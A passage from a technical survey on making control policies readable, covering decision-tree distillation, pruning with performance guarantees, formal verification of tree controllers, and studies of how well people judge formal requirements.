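| XCON in 1987 | 6,200 | 19,216,900 | 160 years |

Changes add to the work, because an engineer who edits one rule in a set of 100 has 99 pairs to check again. When half of XCON's rules changed in a year, about three quarters of all its pairs included at least one changed rule, since only about a quarter consisted of two unchanged rules.

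These figures overstate the work in one respect, because most pairs are harmless. Two rules can't conflict if they have the same action or can never apply at the same time. If 50 of the 100 rules run the pump and 50 stop it, only 50 × 50 = 2,500 pairs have different actions. A computer can quickly find which of those overlap by comparing the range each rule allows for each variable. Rule A restricts only the level and rule B only the price, so they overlap whenever the level is above 95 and the price is below 10. A person then only has to judge whether each overlap matters.

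The figures are too low in other respects. Some faults need three rules to combine, and 100 rules can form 161,700 groups of three. Others depend on a chain in which one rule creates the conditions for the next, as in the example with power supplies and cooling boards. Wording the rules more exactly doesn't remove the problem, because people also misjudge formal specifications.

Arithmetic supports the pairwise argument more than experiments do. Most of the errors that Wool counted can arise from a single rule, Soloway doesn't say which XCON changes went wrong, and the MD-11 pilots didn't have the rules to compare. Researchers could test the argument by giving operators rule sets of different sizes that contain either a faulty rule or a faulty pair of rules, and measuring how often they find each kind of fault.

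### The leaves of a tree do not overlap

The pairwise argument does not apply in the same way to a decision tree, because every state leads to exactly one leaf. Leaves therefore can't conflict, and their order doesn't matter. In a tree with 100 leaves, none of the 4,950 pairs overlap, so a reader can check whether any leaf runs the pump when the tank is nearly full by looking at each of the 100 paths once. A distilled tree should be easier to audit for this kind of fault than a firewall with the same number of rules.

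An engineer can lose this advantage by writing the paths as rules and then shortening them. In the repaired pump tree described earlier, when power is cheap, the pump runs only while the tank is less than 90 per cent full. If someone dropped the level condition to make that rule easier to read, it would overlap with the rule that stops the pump at 90 per cent, and the tank could overflow again.

Leaves also affect each other over time, because the action in one leaf changes the state, which determines the leaf that applies next. The pump's rapid switching at 40 per cent, for example, comes from two leaves that never apply to the same state. A tree with 100 leaves has 100 × 99 = 9,900 possible moves from one leaf to a different one. Many of these can't happen in the plant, since a tank can't go from 20 to 90 per cent full in a minute. An engineer can list the moves that do occur by running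 a simulation, but a reader can't get that list from the tree alone.

Rules can be hard to understand even when they don't overlap. Remy, a program by Winstein and Balakrishnan (2013), designs methods for congestion control, which computers use to decide how fast to send data over a shared network. It divides the sender's measurements into separate regions and chooses an action for each one. The resulting methods had well over a hundred rules. In simulations, they often outperformed methods designed by people, but Winstein and Balakrishnan could not fully explain why they worked. Each rule is a simple instruction to adjust the sending rate, but its effect depends on the queue of data that earlier actions have created and on what the other senders are doing.

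Nobody writes the leaves of a distilled tree, so a reader can't check them against an author's reasons. With firewalls and XCON, people wrote the rules for a purpose, and a puzzled reader could in principle ask a colleague why a rule was there. But engineers can fit a new distilled tree when the plant changes, instead of patching the old one for years as DEC did with XCON. The new tree may have different tests near the top, though, and an operator who has learned the old one may then have to start again.

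## Can a policy be made small enough to read without losing what matters?

Engineers can often shrink a policy to a readable size with little loss of average performance. On many benchmarks, a tree with 15 nodes or fewer performs as well or nearly as well as one with hundreds or thousands. But average performance is a poor guide to performance in rare states, where incidents tend to happen, and several ways of shrinking a policy remove the branches for those states first. All of the evidence on shrinking trees comes from simulators and mathematical models, not from operators.

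### Searching for the best small tree

Distillation starts from a large policy and tries to copy it. An engineer can instead fix the size of the tree in advance and search for the best policy that fits. Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, do this with mixed-integer linear programming, a standard technique in which a solver maximises a total subject to a list of constraints. Here the total is the expected reward:

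Σ x(s, a) × R(s, a)

R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and x(s, a) is how often the controller does so, with later steps counting for less. The constraints require each test to use one variable and one threshold, and each leaf to hold one action. They also set x(s, a) to zero unless the tree leads from s to a, and keep the frequencies consistent with how the system moves between states. As it searches, the solver calculates an upper limit on the reward any tree of that size could achieve. If the best tree found so far reaches the limit, no tree of that size can do better, and more reward requires a larger tree.

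Vos and Verwer set the depth to three, which allows seven tests and eight leaves, or 15 nodes, the same size as the driving policy that crowd workers read in Tambwekar and Gombolay's experiment. Vos and Verwer tried 13 small tasks and scored each tree from 0, for random actions, to 1, for the best policy of any size. The tree scored at least 0.92 in eight tasks. In one of these, switching the traffic lights at a road junction, it scored 1.00. In another, where a robot crosses a three-dimensional grid, a tree with seven tests did as well as one with 68 tests that copied the best policy exactly.

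The trees for the other five tasks scored between 0.43 and 0.70. In two of these tasks, a network administrator chooses which computer to restart, and each crashed computer makes its neighbours more likely to crash. A tree with eight leaves can't include all nine actions available in one of these networks, although a tree of the same size scored 0.92 on another network with nine actions.

The search also revealed a weakness of distillation. In one task, a player crosses a frozen lake of 12 by 12 squares, slipping at random and trying to avoid holes. The best policy of any size succeeded in 92 per cent of runs, the best small tree the solver found in 66 per cent, and a VIPER tree of the same depth in 11 per cent. The VIPER tree used some of its leaves to copy the best policy's actions on the right side of the lake, which that policy often crosses. But the VIPER tree never reached that side,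 and it had too few leaves left to avoid the holes on the left. A poor result from a small distilled tree is therefore weak evidence that the task needs a large one.

The method needs a complete mathematical model of the system, including the probability of every move between states, which few plants have. It is also slow. Within two hours, the solver proved its tree was the best possible in seven of the 13 tasks, and on the largest, noughts and crosses with 2,424 states, its tree did worse than VIPER's.

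### Why reinforcement learning struggles to find small trees

Reinforcement learning can search for a small tree directly, using only a simulator. The method by Topin and colleagues works this way. At each step, the learner either acts or checks a condition, such as whether the tank is less than 40 per cent full, and a separate reward for these checks controls the size of the tree. For the result to be a tree, each choice can depend only on the results of the checks so far, not on the readings themselves.

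Kohler, Akrour and Preux (2026), in *Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes*, show that a good small tree can be hard to learn even when one exists. In their four-square grid, the best tree tests only which column the agent is in, then moves right from the left column and down from the right column. Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, found this tree in only 3 per cent of runs. When it received the agent's square as input and did not have to produce a tree, it found the best policy in 50 per cent of runs. In many of their experiments, the learner settled on a tree with no tests, which always takes the same action.

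Learning is difficult because one answer can describe many states. "The tank is less than 40 per cent full" is true at 39 per cent and at 2 per cent, but running the pump has a different value at each level. The mix of states that share an answer also changes whenever the policy changes, so the learner's estimates keep going out of date. Kohler and colleagues tested this explanation with a sorting task in which actions don't affect what comes next, and the same algorithms consistently found the best tree. They recommend copying a network or fixing the tree's shape in advance. So in practice, most engineers start with a policy that is too large and cut it down.

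### Pruning a large tree

Pruning replaces a branch of a finished tree with a single leaf. The simplest methods cut everything below a certain depth, or cut branches in which nearly all the training examples have the same action. Ringer and Tokic compared both with their own method, which removes the least visited nodes first, and found that theirs did better in most environments. It repeats these steps:

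1. Run the policy and count the visits to each node.
2. Remove a batch of the least visited nodes and merge any neighbouring leaves that now have the same action.
3. Run the new tree and measure its average reward.
4. Keep the cut if the reward is high enough. Otherwise, split the batch in half and try each half separately.

When no more nodes can go, the program retries the cuts that failed earlier, and it stops when those fail too.

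A cut leaves a high enough reward if it stays within a limit on the loss per step and doesn't take the reward below a floor set for the whole process. Suppose the original tree earns 200, the limit per step is 10 and the floor is 160. The first cut must leave a reward of at least 190. If it leaves 191, the next must leave at least 181, so a series of small losses can bring the reward down to 160. If a cut raises the reward to 230, the requirement for the next stays at 190, so one lucky result doesn't block further pruning.

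Ringer and Tokic copied neural networks into decision trees with at most 1,024 leaves, then pruned the trees. In the hardest tasks, most of the loss in performance came from the copying, before any pruning. On the half-cheetah robot, the unpruned tree scored 5,023 on average and the network 8,898. On a walking robot, the tree scored 1,815 and the network 3,917. Ringer and Tokic think the limit on leaves was probably to blame. So if a pruned tree is said to "keep 95 per cent of its performance", that may mean 95 per cent of the performance of a tree that was already far worse than the network.

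In their tests on landing a simulated spacecraft, reward changed unevenly as the tree shrank. The network's reward averaged 262, with a spread of 64 on either side.

| Leaves | Average reward | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | ± 95.5 |
| 654 | 219.0 | ± 125.5 |
| 126 | 163.5 | ± 149.8 |
| 117 | 149.0 | ± 162.1 |
| 32 | 206.4 | ± 91.0 |
| 31 | 168.2 | ± 157.2 |
| 29 | 185.3 | ± 130.5 |

The tree with 32 leaves did better than the one with 126, which suggests that some of the extra branches hurt performance. Ringer and Tokic saw similar gains elsewhere and suspect that the original trees had fitted accidental details of their training data. But the scores vary so widely that the 43-point gap may be partly luck. Chance could easily produce a gap that size if each tree were tested on ten landings, but almost certainly not if each were tested on a thousand. Choosing the highest-scoring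 of hundreds of pruned trees also makes it likely that the chosen tree's score is partly luck.

The change from 32 leaves to 31 is more worrying for an operator. The average fell by 38 points and the spread rose from 91 to 157. If that isn't chance, the missing leaf probably mattered a great deal, but only in some landings.

### Pruning with a guarantee

An engineer with a full mathematical model can calculate a tree's performance exactly instead of estimating it from test runs. Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues (2026), in *dtControl 2+ε*, present a program that does this. The user chooses a margin ε, and the program returns a tree that is ε-optimal, meaning that its expected result is within ε of the best achievable:

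|V(tree) − V(best)| ≤ ε

Each V is the expected result from the system's starting state. If the goal is to reach a target, V is the probability of reaching it.

In one example, a robot on a hillside grid has to reach a place in need of repair without hitting an obstacle. It can move in four directions, but each move has a 10 per cent chance of sliding it south instead. An older version of the program that turns policies into decision trees wrote the best policy as a tree with 33 nodes. The new version first removed decisions that make no difference, such as those for the left-hand column of the grid, which the robot never enters if it follows the best policy. The resulting tree had 21 nodes and gave the robot exactly the same chance of success.

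With ε set to 0.001, which let the tree perform up to a tenth of a percentage point worse, it shrank to five nodes. Its policy sends the robot up to the top edge, then right to the far edge, then down. An operator could memorise this in seconds. It is slightly worse than the best policy because the robot sometimes goes up when going right would be safer, and may slide back several times and hit an obstacle.

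Some of the program's cuts can never break the guarantee. It can drop a state if:

- the controller never reaches it;
- every action there is equally good;
- the system will pass through the same later state whatever the controller does in the meantime;
- the best and worst possible results from that state differ by less than ε.

Kinská and colleagues prove that any tree that fits the remaining decisions is ε-optimal. The program can also stop growing a branch when most of its states have the same action, or prune the finished tree, but these cuts are riskier. It therefore calculates the exact value of each pruned tree, keeps the cut that loses the least value, and repeats until any further cut would push the loss above ε. If stopping early loses too much value, it regrows the tree with a stricter rule.

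Kinská and colleagues tested the program on 38 models, most of them with between 40,000 and 500,000 states, and kept the smallest tree from 12 versions of the method. They call a tree with at most 15 nodes "explainable", a limit based on their own judgement and not on tests with readers. The program produced 15 trees of that size with no loss allowed, 28 with ε at one in a million, and 30 with ε at 0.01. On 12 of the models, its best trees were more than a hundred times smaller than those of the older version.

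With ε at 0.01, 18 of the 38 trees had just one node. The most extreme case was a model of five processes that compete for a shared resource, where the older program needed 171,373 nodes. The goal was for one particular process to reach a certain stage eventually. Every choice achieves this with probability 1, so nearly all those nodes recorded decisions that didn't matter. This is good evidence that a tree can be enormous even when the task is easy. The goal was also undemanding, since the process could take a week to reach the stage instead of a second and still satisfy it.

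A one-node tree can be less informative than it looks. If a leaf's action isn't available in the current state, the controller picks one of the available actions at random. An operator who reads "always do A" would still need to know when A is unavailable, and wouldn't know what the controller will do then. Kinská and colleagues point out that users can switch off the cuts that rely on random choices, but the trees would then probably be larger.

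### Putting more into each node

Using more complex tests at each node can also make a tree smaller. For instance, one oblique test, which combines several features, can replace the long series of single-feature tests needed to approximate a slanted boundary.

*Algebraically explainable controllers* (Jüngermann, Křetínský and Weininger, 2023) studies a cruise controller that must keep a car at a safe distance from the one in front. The controller allows every safe action in each state, to leave the driver as much freedom as possible. Its decision tree had 869 nodes with axis-parallel tests, and 369 when oblique tests were also allowed. Experts had earlier written an equivalent tree by hand with only 11 nodes, using formulas from physics as tests. Jüngermann and colleagues developed a way to find such formulas automatically and obtained a tree that also has 11 nodes, five of them tests.

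One of the handwritten tests checks whether the car could speed up for one step, then brake as hard as possible, and still keep a safe distance if the car in front braked immediately. That description is easy to understand, but the formula behind it has six terms, including the squares of both speeds, and few people could calculate it in their heads while driving. The smaller tree is therefore much easier to describe but harder to trace. An operator also has to trust that the formula matches the description, which isn't necessary when a test only compares one reading with one threshold.

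Formulas in the leaves also make a tree harder to read. Vos and Verwer mention an early method that put linear models in the leaves, and they judge the results hard to interpret. Counting the numbers in such a tree supports their judgment. For the half-cheetah robot, the six weighted sums in each leaf take 108 numbers. A tree with eight leaves has only 15 nodes but contains 864 of these numbers, more than three times as many as the small neural network described earlier.

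If two branches of a tree are identical, an engineer can also shrink the tree by drawing the branch once and connecting both places to it. In *Explaining Control Policies through Predicate Decision Diagrams*, Chakraborty, Dubslaff and colleagues (2025) convert trees into such diagrams without changing what the controller does in any state it was built for. On one benchmark, the number of tests fell by 96 per cent, from 8,648 to 344.

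That result was exceptional. Of the 25 controllers Chakraborty and colleagues tested, eight became smaller as diagrams, eight stayed the same size and nine grew. By geometric mean, the diagrams had 84 per cent as many tests as the trees, or about 96 per cent without the exceptional case. Some grew because every path in a diagram has to apply its tests in the same order, whereas each branch of a tree can start with whichever test is most useful there. The two kinds of saving also conflict. In early trials, oblique tests led to less sharing and larger diagrams, probably because two weighted sums are rarely identical.

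Shared branches have been compared to avoiding repeated code in software, and are expected to be easier to understand. This is plausible for someone describing a policy, because they only have to learn each branch once. Tracing a decision takes about the same effort as in a tree without shared branches. During an incident, though, an operator who works backwards from an action may find several routes into a shared branch, where a tree would have only one.

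All of these methods keep the policy's behaviour but change what the reader must work to understand. They help most when the operator already knows the concept used in the node, as a driver knows stopping distance.

### Short programs

A short program can express even more, because it can combine formulas, conditions and intermediate results. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a search for such programs that has produced a rule for running data centres. Language models propose changes to a program, automatic tests run and score each version, and a database keeps promising versions as starting points for the next round. Unlike distillation, the search doesn't need a neural controller to copy.

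The rule helps Borg, the system that assigns computing jobs to machines in Google's data centres. According to VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code*, the rule targets "stranded resources", such as idle processors that no new job can use because the machine's memory is full. Placing jobs with different needs on the same machine reduces this waste. Google DeepMind reports that the rule had been in use for over a year by May 2025 and recovered an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing resources. Google Cloud repeats the figure, but it isn't an independent source because it is part of the same company.

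Google DeepMind says people can interpret readable code, find errors in it, predict what it will do and deploy it easily. These advantages matter to the engineers who maintain a system, but the company does not report testing whether data-centre operators could predict the rule's decisions or use it to diagnose an incident. The rule is also only one part of Borg, so someone who understands it completely may still not know why a particular job went to a particular machine.

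Even so, this is the strongest example here of a compact policy in real infrastructure, because it has worked for a long time at a very large scale. The task probably suits a short rule because a badly placed job wastes only a little capacity, whereas a wrong action by a pump controller can flood a building.

The *AlphaEvolve* white paper reports that scoring programs on several measures often improves the result even when only one measure matters, perhaps because it keeps a wider variety of programs in the search. An engineer could therefore score a policy's length and its performance in emergencies separately, instead of relying on a good average to cover both.

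### Rare states and the limits of an average

The main objection to shrinking a policy is that incidents happen in rare states, which contribute little to an average. Suppose the village pump has a branch that stops it when the tank is more than 90 per cent full, and that the controller needs this branch on only one night in 2,000, when it is windy enough and power is cheap for long enough. A program that prunes the least-visited branches first will try removing this one early. If it checks the reward over 100 simulated nights, there is a 95 per cent chance that none of them needs the branch (0.9995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95), in which case the reward stays the same and the program accepts the cut.

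Ringer and Tokic rely on this check to protect crucial nodes. It works for a node that matters in one of every ten runs, but it can't protect a state that never comes up in the test runs.

An exact calculation avoids this problem by including every state in the model, however rare, but it still weights each one by its probability. If a run enters the neglected states with probability p, and the controller then loses at most L, the expected loss is at most p × L. If V is the probability that the pump gets through the night without an overflow, removing the branch makes an overflow certain on one night in 2,000, so the loss is 1/2,000 × 1 = 0.0005. This is within an ε of 0.001, so the program could return a tree that allows an overflow every time the emergency occurs. On average, one village would have a flood about every five and a half years, and a company that ran the same tree in 1,000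 villages would have one every two nights.

Kinská and colleagues separate safe cuts from risky ones, which gives partial protection. One safe cut compares the best and worst possible results from a state, regardless of how often the state occurs. At 95 per cent full with cheap power, the worst choice leads to an overflow and the best avoids it, so this cut would leave the state alone. VIPER's weighting uses a similar idea. The later pruning step has no such protection, because it uses only the total loss.

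In one of their examples, two stations share a communication line, and the controller is designed to minimise the expected time until both have delivered their messages. Raising ε from one in a million to 0.01 shrinks the tree from five nodes to three and removes the branch for collisions between messages. The smaller tree barely increases the expected time in this model, perhaps because a collision leaves the controller few actions to choose from. But a technician who consulted that tree after a collision would find nothing about collisions.

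A bound on average performance also leaves out several things that matter to an operator:

- **Other starting points.** The guarantee holds from one starting state. An operator who takes manual control and hands the pump back with the tank at an unusual level may put it in a state that the program dropped as unreachable. The tree will still give an action there, but nobody has checked it.
- **Errors in the model.** A failed sensor, or a neighbouring controller that closes the reservoir valve, can make a supposedly rare state common.
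- **Anything missing from the goal.** When Jüngermann and colleagues' program was free to choose one safe action in each state, it produced a cruise controller with three nodes. The car slows to its minimum speed and stays there. It never crashes, but it is useless as a cruise controller.

Engineers can reduce these gaps by penalizing an overflow much more heavily, so that L is large and even a small p matters. They can also require the tree to be within ε of the best result from every state on a list of emergencies, as well as from the usual starting state. Both changes would probably make the tree larger, and the list would cover only the emergencies somebody had thought of.

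Someone who reads a pruned tree can't see what is missing from it. In the pump example, the tree without the overflow branch looks tidier than the one with it. Ringer and Tokic's program records every accepted cut and its effect on the reward, and an engineer could use that record to check whether any emergency branches were removed before the tree goes into service. For their spacecraft, going from 1,024 leaves to 32 means reviewing 992 lost leaves.

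## What can stand in for reading when a policy is too large?

When a policy is too large to read, software can check every part of it against a written requirement. For a fault that someone can describe in advance, this works better than reading. Partial displays and written summaries of a large tree can help an operator trace decisions or describe the policy, but both may omit the state that causes an incident. Most of the evidence comes from the researchers who built the tools. The experiments on whether people can judge a written requirement used volunteers from the general public and some specialists, not operators.

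### Checking every leaf

Each leaf of an axis-parallel tree covers a box, meaning a range of values for each measurement, and has one action for the whole box. The original five-node tree for the village pump has three boxes:

| Leaf | Level | Price | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 40 per cent | Any | Run |
| 2 | 40 per cent or more | Below 10 cents | Run |
| 3 | 40 per cent or more | 10 cents or more | Stop |

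Suppose the requirement is that the pump never runs when the tank is more than 95 per cent full. A program takes each leaf that runs the pump and checks whether its box includes levels above 95. The first box ends at 40, so it is safe. The second has no upper limit, so the program reports a counterexample, a state that breaks the requirement, such as a level of 97 and a price of 6 cents. If neither box contained such a state, the requirement would hold for every possible combination of readings, including those that never came up in testing.

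The check takes at most two comparisons per input in each leaf. For the data-centre tree, with 143 inputs and 2,000 leaves, a computer can do all of the comparisons (up to 572,000) in well under a second. Oblique tests give the regions slanted sides, so the program needs a more general solver, but it still checks one leaf at a time.

This covers only single decisions. Whether the tank can overflow in the next day also depends on how fast the pump fills it and the village empties it. To check for overflow, the program needs a model of the tank and must follow every sequence of leaves the controller could pass through.

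### VIPER's proofs for Pong and cart-pole

Bastani and colleagues ran this kind of check on their 31-node tree for simplified Pong. They wanted to prove that the ball never gets past the paddle, however long the game lasts. A solver can't examine an endless game, so they reduced the problem to 40 steps. If a ball that starts anywhere in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps, it will keep returning forever. They wrote the ball's movement and the tree's decisions as linear equations and inequalities, then had the solver Z3 look for a starting position from which the ball doesn't return within 40 steps.

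Z3 found the starting position described earlier, near the edge of the screen, where the paddle oscillates and may miss the ball. The neural network that the tree had copied did not have this fault, so distillation had probably introduced it, although the researchers couldn't rule out other faults in the network. They found they could fix the problem by either adding a test to the tree or making the paddle one unit longer. After either repair, Z3 proved that no counterexamples remained. Each check took just under five seconds.

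The same paper contains three other kinds of proof:

| Task | Tree | What the researchers established | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified Pong | 31 nodes | The repaired controller never loses | Just under 5 s |
| Cart-pole | 3 nodes | The pole stays up for the first ten steps | 1.5 s |
| Cart-pole, with formulas in the leaves | 3 nodes | The system settles at its target if it starts close to it | 3.9 s |
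| Atari Pong | 769 nodes | In five states, small changes in the readings don't alter the action | Just under 2.9 s per state |

The largest tree, which plays the Atari game, has the weakest guarantee because Bastani and colleagues had no mathematical model of how the game moves and so couldn't prove that the tree wins. They could only measure how far the readings would have to change before the tree chose a different action, but a tree can choose the same wrong action over a wide range of readings. The cart-pole proofs rely on simplified equations for the pole's movement. An engineer who wants a strong guarantee for a pump therefore needs a good model of the tank and pipes, which may be harder to get than the tree.

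### What a solver can't always decide

Schilling, Lukina and colleagues (2023) proved in *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time* that the problem is undecidable in general, meaning that no program can determine, for every tree and system, whether the system reaches its goal without entering an unsafe state. This holds even for the simplest systems, in which the action alone determines how the state changes. Such a system can imitate any computer program, with the state serving as the program's memory and each pass through the tree carrying out one step. A method that worked for every tree could therefore determine whether any program will ever finish, which is known to be impossible.

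The problem becomes decidable if the question covers only a fixed number of steps, such as the next 30 decisions. Schilling and colleagues proved that, for the simplest systems, this version is PSPACE-complete. This means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Every known method can take exponentially longer as the problem grows, in the worst case. For a tree with 100 leaves, checking ten decisions ahead could mean following 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, sequences.

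These are worst cases, and many real controllers are much easier to check. Schilling and colleagues developed a method that follows a whole set of states at once:

1. Start with every state the system might begin in.
2. Calculate a region that is certain to contain every state the system could reach before the next decision.
3. Pass that region down the tree, and split it wherever it crosses a threshold.
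4. Repeat from each piece, using the action in the leaf it reached.

The second step covers the time between decisions, which Bastani and colleagues' method leaves out. If a controller acts once a minute, the tank might exceed its limit after 30 seconds and be back below it when the controller next checks. A proof that covers only whole minutes would miss this.

The calculated region may be larger than the true one. If it stays clear of every unsafe state, the real system does too. If it touches one, the danger may come only from the approximation, so the method can fail to prove a safe controller safe. Sometimes the region stops growing because the system only returns to states the program has already covered, and the proof then holds for unlimited time. This happened with a five-node cart-pole tree. In an early attempt at a harder version, in which the pole starts hanging down, the researchers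 could not verify the controller.

The largest tree that Schilling and colleagues tested had 177 nodes and flew a simulated drone along a corridor for up to 30 decisions. Its 89 leaves allow far too many sequences to check one by one, but the program finished within minutes (the paper gives both 84 seconds and 6.5 minutes). A region of states often falls inside a single leaf, or across several leaves with the same action, so the program doesn't need to split it. They found that the difficulty of verifying a tree depended mainly on how often regions crossed thresholds, so the number of nodes is a poor guide to it.

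### How far verification favours trees over small networks

Trees were usually faster to check than a neural network for Pong. Bastani and colleagues used a tool called Reluplex to measure how far the readings could change before the network chose a different action, in the same five states they had used for the 769-node tree. Reluplex took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds for four of the states and had not finished the fifth after an hour. The same measurement took under three seconds per state for the 769-node tree and 36 to 40 seconds for the 7,967-node DAgger tree.

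The other comparison involves the drone, whose original neural controller Ivanov and colleagues verified in 2019. They split the starting states into 16 groups, each of which took between 10 and 59 minutes, or about 3 to 16 hours in total if the groups ran one after another. Schilling and colleagues verified their tree for all the starting states at once. However, the two teams used different software, and a proof about the tree doesn't apply to the network it copied.

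Both comparisons use early tools for networks. Schilling and colleagues list many later ones, which are compared in a yearly competition, so the gap may now be smaller. The general problem is undecidable for both kinds of controller. Networks with continuous outputs also have an advantage when a method follows whole regions of states, because they tend to give similar actions in similar states, whereas a tree can switch abruptly at a threshold.

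Easier verification is a reason to prefer a tree to a large network, but only a weak reason to prefer a tree of 1,000 leaves to the network with 16 hidden units described earlier. That network has at most 65,536 on-off patterns, and a solver can check a requirement about single decisions one pattern at a time, just as it checks a tree one leaf at a time. At a millisecond per pattern, this would take 66 seconds. With 40 hidden units, it could take about 35 years, so a tool would have to rule out most patterns without examining them.

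### Who checks the requirement?

A proof shows that a policy meets a requirement, but a person still has to judge whether the requirement is the right one. A pump that never runs meets the requirement never to run when the tank level is above 95 per cent. An engineer might therefore add a second requirement that the level must exceed 40 per cent at some time in the next hour. But the level could exceed 40 per cent in the first minute, which meets the requirement, and the tank could then drain. Checking a proved controller means looking for gaps like this, which people are not good at.

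Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, tested 62 people, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Participants saw a map for a game of capture the flag and a set of requirements for a player's route, written in signal temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must happen and when. They had to decide whether every route that met the requirements would win, some could lose, or no route could meet the requirements.

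On average, they were right 45 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random guessing among the three answers. Half of the sets of requirements did guarantee a win, so someone who always gave that answer would have scored about 50 per cent. The requirements were short, at 17 to 49 symbols.

People did best when the requirements guaranteed a win. When the requirements allowed a loss, people were wrong significantly more often than right. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning route and stopped when they found it. For a plant, this is the more dangerous mistake because it means approving a requirement that permits an accident.

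Participants who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were just as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. Participants saw the requirements as a formula, as indented English text or as a decision tree. They tended to prefer the English, but the format did not significantly affect their accuracy, so translating a requirement into plain words is not enough to reveal its gaps.

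Siu then worked with Hurley, Paleja and others on *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (2024), which tried to improve people's accuracy by having them draw routes. They asked 55 people a simpler yes-or-no question, whether the requirements guaranteed a win. Before answering, some participants had to draw routes that met the requirements, either three that won for a "yes" or one that lost for a "no". One group also had software that checked whether each route met the requirements.

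Average accuracy was 65 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The group that drew no routes scored 62 per cent, the group that drew routes without the software's feedback scored 66, and the group that drew them with feedback scored 67. The differences between groups were not statistically significant. Three winning examples can't rule out a losing one, so someone who wrongly believed the requirements were safe could complete the exercise without discovering the mistake.

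Neither experiment involved a real plant, and operators would know much more about their own plant than the participants knew about the game. An operator who has seen a tank overflow may think of that danger immediately. But operators would probably have little practice with the notation, and requirements for a real plant would often be longer. Siu and colleagues suggest showing people examples of the behaviour a requirement permits, and having them choose the best of several requirements instead of approving a single one. They did not test either idea.

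An operator is unlikely to write or check a proof during a shift, but can use a related tool called a runtime monitor. It compares what the system is doing with the requirement, rather than proving something about every possible state. The software that checked people's routes in Hurley and colleagues' experiment works this way. For the pump, a monitor could sound an alarm when the pump runs above 95 per cent. It could also warn the operator when the village draws water faster than the rate assumed in the proof, in which case the proof no longer applies. But a monitor doesn't show why the controller acted as it did.

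### Showing the current path

The simplest partial view of a tree is the path that led to the current action, with the readings filled in. In a balanced tree with 2,000 leaves, that path is only about a dozen lines long. The operator can compare each line with a gauge and see at once whether a strange action comes from a faulty reading. This view suits an alarm better than any other substitute, although the evidence for it is thin. Novices ignored the table of highlighted rules in the autopilot training program described earlier, but trained pilots performed better with a display that described what the aircraft was doing.

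The path shows why the controller is in one leaf, but not what would move it to another. Suppose the pump is running with the level at 38 per cent and power at 12 cents. The path is a single test, "level below 40", so the operator can guess that the pump will stop soon. But in a large tree, the nearest leaf with a different action may be on a branch that shares almost no tests with the current path.

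Bastani and colleagues' calculation for Atari Pong could fill this gap because it finds the smallest change in the readings that would alter the action. A display could use it to add a line such as "the pump stops if the level rises by 2 points". The calculation took under three seconds for a tree with 769 nodes, which is fast enough for an alarm. The researchers used it to evaluate controllers, so nobody has shown that such a display would work for operators in practice. The display would also leave out tests on the path that didn't affect the action, unless the software checked for them separately.

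### Showing the most-used branches

Another kind of partial view keeps the branches that handle the most cases. *AI/ML for Network Security* (Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool for this called Trustee, which fits decision trees to the outputs of a black-box model and selects the one that copies the model most faithfully. It then ranks that tree's branches by the number of samples each one classifies and keeps the top k. The user chooses k, and the researchers suggest starting with ten. The result depends partly on which samples Trustee draws, so it repeats the whole process, typically ten times, and keeps the tree that agrees best with the others.

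Most of the models Jacobs and colleagues examined classify network traffic instead of controlling anything. One, a random forest for detecting 13 kinds of attack, produced a tree with 899 nodes, which they considered largely impossible to understand. They cut it to three branches, which covered only about 21 per cent of the samples, going by the percentages in their diagram. Each branch identified one attack, and the researchers had balanced the data so that each kind of attack, and harmless traffic, made up about 7 per cent. A view of the "top" branches may therefore cover only a minority of cases, so it would be useful to print the coverage beside it.

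Even so, the small view exposed a serious fault. The first test separated every example of the Heartbleed attack from the rest of the data by the size of the largest packet the server sent back. This led the researchers to look at the recordings, where they noticed that the attacker had never closed the connection between messages. The model had detected Heartbleed perfectly in the original data, but when the researchers generated 1,000 new attacks that did close the connection, it missed all of them.

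They found similar faults in other models:

- A neural network that seemed to recognise encrypted VPN traffic almost perfectly was relying on differences in how the two kinds of traffic had been recorded. The tree that revealed this had only seven nodes.
- A model for detecting attacks relied on a value that showed whether traffic came from inside or outside the test network. On traffic from a real campus network, it missed all 1,344 denial-of-service attempts.

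*In Search of netUnicorn* (2023), a later paper on collecting better training data, reports that Trustee helped find shortcuts of this kind in other models. It traces one to a network where nearly all the computers that produced harmless traffic had the same value in one field. The researchers changed how they collected the data to remove such shortcuts.

The VPN example also shows how a tree can mislead. The seven-node tree matched the network on every test case and used only three bytes of each recording. According to the tree, altering those three bytes should have made the network misclassify all the VPN traffic. The network's accuracy did not change, because it could use other bytes that carried the same information. Its accuracy fell to about that of a coin toss only when the researchers altered the first 128 bytes. A tree can therefore reveal what kind of shortcut a network uses but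 still be wrong about how the network will behave when conditions change, which is what an operator needs to know in an incident.

Jacobs and colleagues did all of this investigation themselves, with detailed knowledge of network traffic and as much time as they needed. They intend Trustee for network operators but say that user studies with operators are still necessary. For now, the evidence supports it as a tool for engineers to find faults before a model goes into service.

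Engineers can also build a tree that describes only a controller's bad behaviour. *On Reducing Undesirable Behavior in Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2023) does this for behaviour such as sending data more slowly when the network is in good condition. In one example, a tree of depth 8 identified the bad behaviour with 99.92 per cent accuracy, averaged over good and bad cases. For inspection, the researchers used only a depth-3 part of the tree, which was 94.8 per cent accurate. This part is much easier to read, but its error rate is 65 times as high.

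### What a partial view leaves out

Jacobs and colleagues argue that the least-used branches often reflect accidental details of the training data, so a reader can ignore them when explaining a model's main decisions. This is reasonable for finding shortcuts that affect many cases. In a controller, however, the least-used branches may also include those that handle emergencies. Pruning the least-visited branches automatically has the same problem.

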